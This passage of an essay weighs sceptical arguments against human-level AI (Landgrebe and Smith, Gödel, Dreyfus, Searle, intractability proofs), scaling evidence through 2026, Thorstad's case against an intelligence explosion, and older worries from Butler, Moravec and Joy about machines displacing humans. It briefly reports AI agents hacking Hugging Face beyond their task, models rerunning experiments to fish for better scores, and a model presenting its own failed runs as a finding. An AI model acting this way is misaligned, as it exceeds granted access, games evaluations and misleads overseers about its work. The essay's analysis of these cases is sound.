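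Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper moves further toward the weaker claim. Some opponents argue that the brain is a physical system and that a quantum computer could in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this principle is unproven, and that using it would require knowing the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles and everything that affects them from outside. This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle. But they add that they claim only that people cannot obtain the necessary model, not that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. That is a prediction about what people will manage to find out, which is much less secure than a theorem.

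### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

The first step is even weaker. Rapaport points out that most AI researchers want a machine that gets the same results as a person, by whatever means. A pocket calculator does an accountant's sums without reproducing anything in the accountant's head. People also differ in intelligence, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

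Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a perfect emulation. They say that nobody can model even a parrot that immediately solves a new problem while foraging, and that people have no idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness". Yet in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they had accepted that machines can partly emulate the human mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather. Weather forecasts are useful despite being partial, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument doesn't settle how good a partial emulation of the mind has to be.

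They also accept that the program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than people do, though they decline to call it intelligent. Its developers did not have to model a Go player's brain, so at least one intellectual capacity can be matched without brain emulation. The first step of the argument needs a reason why the full range cannot be matched this way.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Jonathan Simon (2024) considers whether people's ability to cope with a world full of complex systems shows that no computer could match them. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the stock market, Simon argues, then people do not cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means muddling through with rules of thumb, a computer might do that too. Landgrebe and Smith reply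 that the argument Simon attacks is flawed but is not theirs. In the same reply, though, they write that humans evolved to cope successfully with constantly changing complex systems. They still have to explain what this success consists of and why a computer could not achieve it.

Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, also distinguishes copying one particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to say exactly where a hurricane now at sea will land, but they can simulate a realistic hurricane. Similarly, a program with human-level intelligence may be possible even if no program could make every choice a particular person would make. His later paper compares this with the drum machines of the 1980s, which people used to make music even though the machines could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

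Simon also doubts the second step, which assumes that people can engineer only what they can predict. He points to the Game of Life, a program that applies a few simple rules to a grid of cells. Often the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that its output merely resembles that of a complex system. The computing-power premise, however, requires only a close enough resemblance in output. Saba (2022), in a review of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the book convincing but makes a similar objection. He recalls John McCarthy's remark that we can build systems we do not understand, and gives as an example programs that rewrite themselves as they run.

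This objection weakens the book as a reason not to worry about AI. An anonymous reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Your Book Review* (2023), suggests that the argument from complexity may count against the possibility of aligning AI rather than the possibility of building it. If people can build intelligent systems but cannot predict them mathematically, they also cannot prove them safe.

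### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in 1989. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument runs in outline:

1. Suppose that a program, *M*, could prove all the arithmetic that a person could ever establish, and nothing false.
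2. By Gödel's theorem there is a true statement, *G*, that *M* cannot prove. Roughly, *G* is the statement "*M* will never prove this."
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true.
4. So the person can establish something that *M* cannot, which contradicts the first step.
5. Since *M* could be any program, no program can match a person.

The third step is the doubtful one. Gödel's reasoning shows that *G* is true *if* *M* is consistent, and *M* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, the person must know that *M* is consistent, and it is hard to see how anybody could know this about a program of billions of learned numbers. The argument also requires that the person make no errors. The essay *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) lists the assumption that an idealized human never endorses a false statement of the relevant kind, and replies that real humans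 make mistakes. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (Savelyev, 2018) includes this condition in a formal version of the argument and concludes that at least one person cannot be both computable and sound (reliably free of error). Someone who thinks that people are computable and fallible can accept that conclusion.

Even if the argument worked, it would show that people and computers differ in a very unusual ability. Simon observes that people might have some non-computable insight into such statements and still deal with everything else in ways a computer could match. A machine that could not prove its own *G* might still design weapons or run a company as well as anyone.

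### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, attacked AI from the side of everyday competence in *What Computers Can't Do*, first published in 1972. In premise form:

1. Human intelligence depends on practical skill, such as recognizing a face or sensing what a situation calls for, and people cannot state this skill as rules.
2. A computer can do only what people have stated for it as rules.
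3. So a computer cannot match human intelligence.

Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his time, when programmers tried to write knowledge down as logical statements. Landgrebe and Smith agree, but think his case lacked the mathematical basis they try to supply. The second premise no longer holds, because a neural network learns what a face looks like from pictures, without anybody writing it down. Machines may therefore be able to learn skills that people cannot explain.

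Defenders can instead point to skills that leave no record to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith argue that "practical intelligence" is one of these. In their view, it works below the level of consciousness and underlies the rest of our thinking, and no relevant training data could ever exist. But robot developers already collect some data of this kind by steering machines through household tasks and recording every movement. Whether they can collect enough is an open practical question, and that uncertainty can't support a claim of impossibility.

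### The proof that learning is intractable

The newest argument in this group is that a suitable program might exist but be too hard to find. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions this possibility in a footnote to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), crediting the mathematician Gil Kalai. An efficient program might be able to converse like a person, but finding it might take exponential resources. The work would then multiply with each small increase in the size of the problem, and no computer would ever finish a large one.

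Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist, and five co-authors say that they have proved something close to this. The argument of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, has this general shape:

1. To create human-like intelligence by machine learning, developers must use examples of how people behave in different situations to find a program that behaves in the same way.
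2. This task is intractable, so no realistic amount of computing would be enough.
3. So developers will not create human-like intelligence by machine learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any systems that appear in the near future will be "at best decoys". If the proof were sound, it would seriously weaken the computing-power premise. It would rebut the claim that today's methods need only more scale. It would also rebut many predictions that computers will help find better methods, as long as those methods learn from examples of human behavior.

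In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy identifies a gap in the second step. The introduction of the paper he criticizes discusses the distribution of situations and human behavior, but the proof in its appendix allows any distribution that a computer can sample from reasonably quickly. Some of these are nothing like human behavior. A good cipher, for example, produces text that looks random to anyone without the key, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can learn to read it from examples. English, by contrast, is full of patterns, and children learn it from a tiny sample.

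Proving that nobody can quickly learn every possible kind of behavior therefore doesn't show that nobody can quickly learn human behavior. To show that, van Rooij and colleagues would have to describe human behavior mathematically and then prove that behavior of this sort is hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks any proof in this style faces fundamental barriers. He does not claim the opposite conclusion, and he agrees with them that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

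Another reason to doubt the conclusion, whatever the details of the argument, is that evolution and childhood together produced human intelligence without solving an intractable problem. This suggests that the task has some structure that a general theorem about arbitrary behavior leaves out. It doesn't prove that machine learning can also produce human intelligence, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years.

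### Understanding and ability

John Searle's Chinese Room, published in 1980, is probably the best-known argument against thinking machines:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the book tells him which symbols to send back.
2. If the rulebook is good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.
3. The man still does not understand Chinese.
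4. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Many critics attack the fourth step or the move to the conclusion. One common reply is that understanding might belong to the whole arrangement of man, book and room. Another, which Aaronson discusses, is that the story leads us to imagine a very simple program, such as a giant table with a stored answer for every possible conversation. His example table has 10 to the power of 10²⁰ entries, while the visible universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any program that fits in a real computer must be far smaller, so it would have to work out its answers rather than look them up, and it is less obvious that such a program understands nothing.

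Whether or not Searle is right, his argument doesn't undermine the computing-power premise. In its second step, he grants that the room answers as well as a native speaker. The premise uses "human-level intelligence" to mean the ability to do the tasks, while Searle's conclusion is about what, if anything, accompanies that ability. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that his objection applies to every test that looks only at outward behavior. Because the objection doesn't depend on how well a machine performs, good performance can't refute it, and it gives no reason to expect poor performance.

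Claims that machines can never be conscious have the same limitation. Landgrebe and Smith borrow another of Searle's ideas, that a computer has a mental life only because people interpret it as having one, much as a dollar bill is money only because people treat it as money. Even if this is correct, a machine can do harm without a mental life, as a heat-seeking missile does when it hits an aircraft. To conclude that AI is not dangerous because it is not conscious, a sceptic needs the extra premise that only a conscious being could do enough harm.

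Simon warned that machines might outdo people at gaining power. Landgrebe and Smith reply that seeking power requires a will, which computers can never have. If "will" means choosing actions that lead to a goal, machines already have it to some degree. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, for example, gained unauthorized access to computers and did harm while carrying out a task that people had set. Machines may be unable to want power as a politician does, but the danger does not depend on an inner experience of wanting.

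"Understanding" has a similar double meaning. Sometimes it means the ability to apply knowledge correctly in unfamiliar circumstances. A machine without that ability would be less capable and in many situations less dangerous, but tests could measure the lack in its performance. A gap in understanding also doesn't guarantee safety. Rapaport remarks that a machine that missed a pun or responded badly in an emergency might still "rule the world".

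### The predictions and the machines of 2026

An argument that some kinds of machine are impossible implies that no one will ever see a machine do certain things. Some of these predictions are specific enough to check.

Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years. The University at Buffalo's press release replied, "not by 2025, not ever". The sceptics' prediction about 2025 was more accurate than Musk's if surpassing human intelligence means doing better than humans at the full range of intellectual tasks.

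Landgrebe and Smith's forecast about conversation has held up poorly. In the first edition of their book, as Rapaport quotes it, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the university announced the book. In 2024 they maintained their position, arguing that after a few exchanges the number of possible conversations exceeds the number of stars in the galaxy, so the training material cannot exist. But a learner that generalizes doesn't need to see every case. Chess programs play superbly in positions that nobody has seen before, even though there are more possible chess games than atoms in the visible universe. Landgrebe and Smith also said that chatbots could not sustain a conversation that meets people's psychologically demanding needs, but this claim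 is so vague that almost no evidence could refute it. Saba went further and doubted that machines could manage dialogue even in a narrow domain.

The first edition said that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, and that this is unattainable. Rapaport thought the standard was wrong, because human drivers don't meet it either and the number of serious accidents is what counts. Such proof may well be unattainable, but Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities with no such proof and nobody at the wheel.

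The 2026 paper predicts that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material, and that well-designed tests will reveal this. Much of its evidence concerns existing tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which top systems scored nearly 80%. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. When a newer test that used private code came out, leading models scored only about 23% on it, though its problems were also longer and harder.

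These are good reasons to distrust the scores. Memorized answers make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken test does not show that a model lacks the ability, and that language models are very effective in software engineering when people carefully review their output.

A better test is whether AI can do work that nobody had done before, since that work could not have been in the training data. AI systems did this in 2026 when they solved open mathematical problems. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a regular domain and that their concern is messy human situations. That reply is consistent with their theory of complex systems, but it gives up their broader prediction about sequences absent from training.

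Their argument is stronger for physical and social tasks. In 2024 they wrote that it is impossible to engineer a machine that can look after young children in a playground or silence a heckler with a witty reply. A chatbot can write the reply in seconds, although delivering it well to a live audience is harder. No robot can yet be trusted to look after the children, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need that ability.

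## Whether more computing power has brought general ability

A sceptic can reject all the impossibility arguments and still doubt that computing power will produce human-level machines. They may accept that a suitable program could exist but argue that companies won't find it by building bigger data centers. The past decade has tested this practical objection on a large scale. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. At that rate, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years.

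### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. It gives a probability to each possible token. The prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

A scaling law is a measured formula that relates this loss to the model's size, the amount of text or the compute. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual form:

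*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the other constants by experiment. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer who divides a compute budget *C* between size and text in the best way gets a simpler law:

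*L* = *E* + *K*/*C*ᵏ

The part above the floor, *K*/*C*ᵏ, is the reducible error. Suppose *k* is 0.05, close to the value researchers at OpenAI measured in 2020. Ten times the compute then divides the reducible error by 10⁰·⁰⁵, a cut of about 11%. If the floor is 1.9 and the loss was 2.9, the new loss is about 2.79, and the model's typical probability for the right token rises from 5.5% to 6.1%. Halving the reducible error would take 2²⁰ times the compute, which is about a millionfold increase, or the whole growth of the past decade.

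These results depend heavily on the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 0.093 on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and a 2022 DeepMind study got 0.154 with different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times the compute at the first value and about 90 times at the second.

Even at the higher values, returns diminish steeply. The implications for ability are much less clear, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most of them are easy. In a mathematics paper, perhaps one token in a thousand depends on having the key idea. A model that learned to find the idea would barely lower its loss, yet it would gain an ability that few people have. Another model might lower its loss by the same amount by getting better at guessing surnames.

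Text also leaves out much of what people do with their intelligence, such as learning a new job over several months or noticing that a client is unhappy. And a model lowers its loss by predicting people's mistakes as well as their insights. Lu points out that the law does not guarantee any level of capability for a given amount of compute. Researchers have to test abilities directly to find out what the extra compute has achieved.

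### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for relying on computing power is Richard Sutton's short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns by trial and reward), looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each field tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search and learning outperformed them once computers were fast enough. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers like to think their own insights matter most.

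The essay is about which methods work best, and the best method can still fall short of human level. Genewein and colleagues also qualify the history, writing that giving more compute to a brute-force search fails on almost everything but toy problems, even on chess. The large gains came when people made the search more efficient, for example by training a network to judge a position without playing it out.

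Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right approach. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that they imitate what people would say, have no goal in the outside world and get no feedback on whether they were right. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend so much on human knowledge.

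Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalize badly to cases unlike their training data, and that developers need to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. LeCun thinks text captures too little of the world, so he wants a new kind of AI that learns from its surroundings. He points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from all their text.

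All three accept that human-level machines are possible. They reject the claim that today's methods need only more compute to get there, and they expect someone to supply what is missing. Developers have begun to do so. Since 2024, companies have trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which gives the models a limited form of the feedback Sutton wants. The systems that produced the mathematical proofs of 2026 combined a neural network with a symbolic program that checks each step, which is close to what Marcus has asked for.

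### How compute and better methods share the credit

Genewein and colleagues split the growth of AI's resources into three parts. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply resources about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. Measured in orders of magnitude, better methods account for a little under half of this growth.

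This division treats methods and compute as independent, but Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that they are not. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, had estimated from published models that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find the innovations responsible. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

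Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, though multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for innovations not included in the tests, the total gain at small scale was about 76-fold.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early Transformer increased efficiency by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors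 give a total gain of about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain when it is measured in logarithms.

The exact figures are uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the largest model tested, which had 29 million parameters, and a small error in an exponent would change the result a lot. Ho's team had looked for progress of this kind in their own data and found almost none. Genewein and colleagues credit many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. But an earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs do.

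If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, compute was not enough by itself, since a developer still using the LSTM would have wasted most of a 2023 computing budget. But the new methods would have helped little on a small computer. Such methods are also hard to discover without large computers, because they look unremarkable on small ones. This supports the version of the computing-power premise in which compute speeds the discovery of new methods.

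The finding partly supports the sceptics. If energy, chip supply or regulation stopped the growth of compute, progress in methods would probably slow too. Forecasts that extrapolate past efficiency gains may also be too confident. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of a series of ever larger models of one recent type appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant twofold advantage when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

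### The record of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence for the power of scaled-up systems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

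On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

These proofs are limited evidence of *general* ability, because mathematics suits machines unusually well. A proof checker shows at once whether a proof is valid, so a system can make a vast number of attempts and keep what works. OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, took some 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to put in that much time. Developers can therefore also increase ability by using more compute to run a finished model, not only to train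 one.

Test scores are now so high that they give little information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods for the research organization RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Both sceptics and believers therefore learn more from how AI performs on real work.

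AI systems became much better at AI research during the year. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that when staff gave OpenAI's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October, up from 23% in March. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended research tasks. The model's choice of experiments made it 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task.

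Models did much worse on whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. After an adjustment for speed, the better result achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance improved their scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The test covered only one technique, and newer models have since replaced the two tested. But GPT-6 Astra still did not fully match the published method, which was probably in its training data.

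The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026), but the best system still fails about five projects in six.

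Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 17, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

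An average of 82% is less impressive than it sounds. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the points may come from the easier parts of each task. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a manager would send such work back. On the other hand, Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Removing tasks that machines have mastered tends to make a test understate how much they can do.

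The November result is strong evidence that human-level intelligence had not arrived, but much weaker evidence that it won't arrive. Scores on real work would count heavily against the computing-power premise only if they stayed flat while compute grew, and most of these scores rose quickly. OpenAI's models are a partial exception, because its leading model averaged 65% in both rounds, while Anthropic's rose from 65% to 82%. If the rounds are comparable, judgment has improved less steadily than benchmark scores.

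Opinions about how close AI is to general ability depend partly on definitions. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and calls Fable 5.2 "almost" that. He excludes physical work and dealing with people, which he acknowledges leaves out most actual jobs. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The survey predates the advances of the past three years, and its 2047 median was already 13 years earlier than the previous survey's.

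A sceptic can still reasonably hold that today's methods will stall before they produce good judgment. But the case for negligible risk requires being nearly certain of this, which is much harder after 2026. It is also much harder to be nearly certain that nobody will find the missing methods while the money and computers are available.

### Whether ability would stop near the human level

Some people who fear AI expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs successively better AI until machines are far more capable than humans. If AI's ability stopped near the human level, it might be less able to displace people.

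The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the explosion. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave humans far behind:

1. The claim is extraordinary, and its supporters have not produced extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and only enormous increases in money and staff kept chips improving at the usual rate.
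3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's work can go faster and the rest cannot, the program will never run more than ten times as fast.
4. Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits. The best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in compute brought roughly linear improvement.

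Thorstad also criticizes the best-known model of an intelligence explosion, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Once the AI does the designing, effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, which is exponential growth and may be slow. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², and the solution reaches infinity after a finite time, which is 18 months with his numbers.

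To support this assumption, Bostrom supposed that the capacity of AI systems had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as the history of hardware and software suggested. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and that capacity is not intelligence. David Chalmers assumed that each gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and cited Alan Turing's invention of the computer as evidence. Thorstad replies that one success at the start of a field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, does not show that later gains would also be proportional.

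These criticisms of the arguments for an explosion are convincing, but Thorstad wrote before AI did much AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, have since tried to measure how much better AI speeds up AI research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when a 1% improvement in methods raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, counting all the ways better AI helps produce better AI. They estimate that this requires each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared.

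So the explosion had not started by September 2026, when they published. But 9% is more than half of the threshold, they think the figure is rising, and both numbers are very uncertain. They agree with Thorstad that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent an explosion even if AI research were fully automated. Machines might also improve quickly at AI research without improving nearly as much at other work.

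Genewein and colleagues describe routes to superintelligence, not all of which require an intelligence explosion. They concede, citing Thorstad, that sustained explosive growth is a strong assumption and that natural processes usually level off. Yet they think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs as well as single systems, because computers have advantages over brains. People can run a program on faster hardware and copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. Copies can share their experience directly, whereas a person who has learned a trade has to teach it slowly to the next person. All these advantages grow with compute.

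If the growth rates described earlier continued for ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. Someone who can run one copy of today's AI now could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Growth would be slower if spending on hardware stopped rising, but Genewein and colleagues expect that the computing cost of a fixed task would still fall by a factor of four a year. A job costing $1 billion today would then cost just under $1,000 after ten years. They also warn that usable text may run out later this decade and that experiments in the physical world take time however fast an AI runs.

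Current systems also suggest that the human level is not a natural stopping point. They are already superhuman in some fields and poor in others, so by the time their weakest abilities reach an ordinary person's level, their strongest will be far above it.

Thorstad could reply that copies face diminishing returns too. Ten thousand agents helped with Navier–Stokes because a computer could check their results. In work without such a check, identical copies might share blind spots, and the models in Epoch AI's test, which rated their own output above better human work, would not be good at correcting each other. This is a reason to doubt that many average machines would together amount to a superintelligence.

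His argument is much weaker against the two-premise argument for danger. He grants, for the sake of discussion, that machines may come close to human intelligence, and denies only that they would then far surpass it. But machines might not need to be far more intelligent than people to compete with them. A system about as able as a competent worker, available in any number of copies at a small fraction of the wage, would already be a serious competitor.

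## Why intelligent machines were expected to displace humans

The idea that machines would compete with people is much older than the computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called *Darwin Among the Machines*. The English writer Samuel Butler wrote it under the name Cellarius. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on mechanization and evolution in the nineteenth century, Butler spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived.

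Butler compared the lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship, and concluded that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans. It appeared to him that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler expected people to become to their machine successors "what the horse and the dog are to man". He did not expect the machines to kill anyone, and thought people would live rather well, because the machines would still need them for fuel, repairs and construction. That dependence would end only if machines could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought was a long way off, though he expected people to do all they could to bring it about. Under the wider definition of existential risk, a permanent life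 as well-kept livestock would still be a catastrophe. The letter is partly a joke (it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine), but the argument still depends on Butler's question of who controls the machines' reproduction.

Butler gave little reason why people should lose out to their own tools, but Hans Moravec gave one in his book *Robot*. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," he wrote. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes the passage at length. Moravec's example was South America, where marsupials lived apart from northern mammals until a land bridge rose at Panama. Northern species with slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems then wiped out almost all the southern marsupials, by his account within a few thousand years.

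This is shaky as a general law. If "superior" means better at surviving the encounter, the law is true by definition and predicts nothing. If it means more intelligent, the law is often false, since humans have not displaced rats or cockroaches. One species displaces another when both need the same scarce resource and the first is better at getting it. Opossums are an exception even in Moravec's example, since they are marsupials that spread north and now live as far away as Canada.

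Moravec's economic argument is stronger because it specifies which resources would be scarce. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, and would drive prices beyond what people could pay. A company that earns more from a field of solar panels than a farmer earns from wheat can outbid the farmer for the land, even if nobody intends for anyone to go hungry. Moravec added that governments could tax the robot industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long time. The argument also assumes that people do not own the robot industries or that they stop owning them, since as owners they would receive the profits and could afford the higher prices.

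Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought Moravec's argument to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine. He set it beside a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Joy called Kaczynski's crimes murderous but found his reasoning hard to dismiss. The passage describes how machines could displace humans without competing with them or having any ambitions. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, and eventually society becomes so complicated that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

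Joy added an emphasis on self-replication. A bomb goes off once, he wrote, but "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control." He saw the same danger in genetically engineered organisms and microscopic robots. This changed the argument, because something that copies itself can do great harm without being intelligent. But Joy did not explain why people would lose control of the copying.

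### Evolution without a ladder

Many people once thought of evolution as a climb from simple creatures to intelligent ones, with humans at the top and something better to follow. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Herbert Spencer extended this idea to the whole universe, describing evolution as a process that builds ever more differentiated and coordinated structures in stars and societies as well as in animals. On this view, intelligent machines are the next step, and their displacement of humans needs no further explanation.

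Spencer's influence is still visible in a 1991 essay in *Artificial Life* by the physicist Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that reproduce and evolve into something other than their original form. They thought humanity might then be the first species "to create its own successor", and that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would be shallow. But they also warned that self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to dismantle even if every government wanted to.

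The essay also contains a more useful idea, independent of Spencer, that machines would evolve by inheriting acquired traits. Biologists call such inheritance Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. A giraffe that stretches its neck does not pass the longer neck on to its young, but human culture does pass on what people learn, and it changes far faster than genes do. Farmer and Belin expected the same of machines, since a designer can write an improvement straight into the next model. At first the designers would be people acting for commercial reasons. Later the machines might redesign themselves, while economic and political pressure pushed their abilities to the human level or beyond.

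Farmer and Belin's main example of artificial life, the computer virus, copied itself and used its host's energy. But a random change to its code almost always broke it, so viruses evolved mainly through the people who rewrote them. Farmer and Belin thought that robust artificial life would require software that could survive changes to itself and learn from experience.

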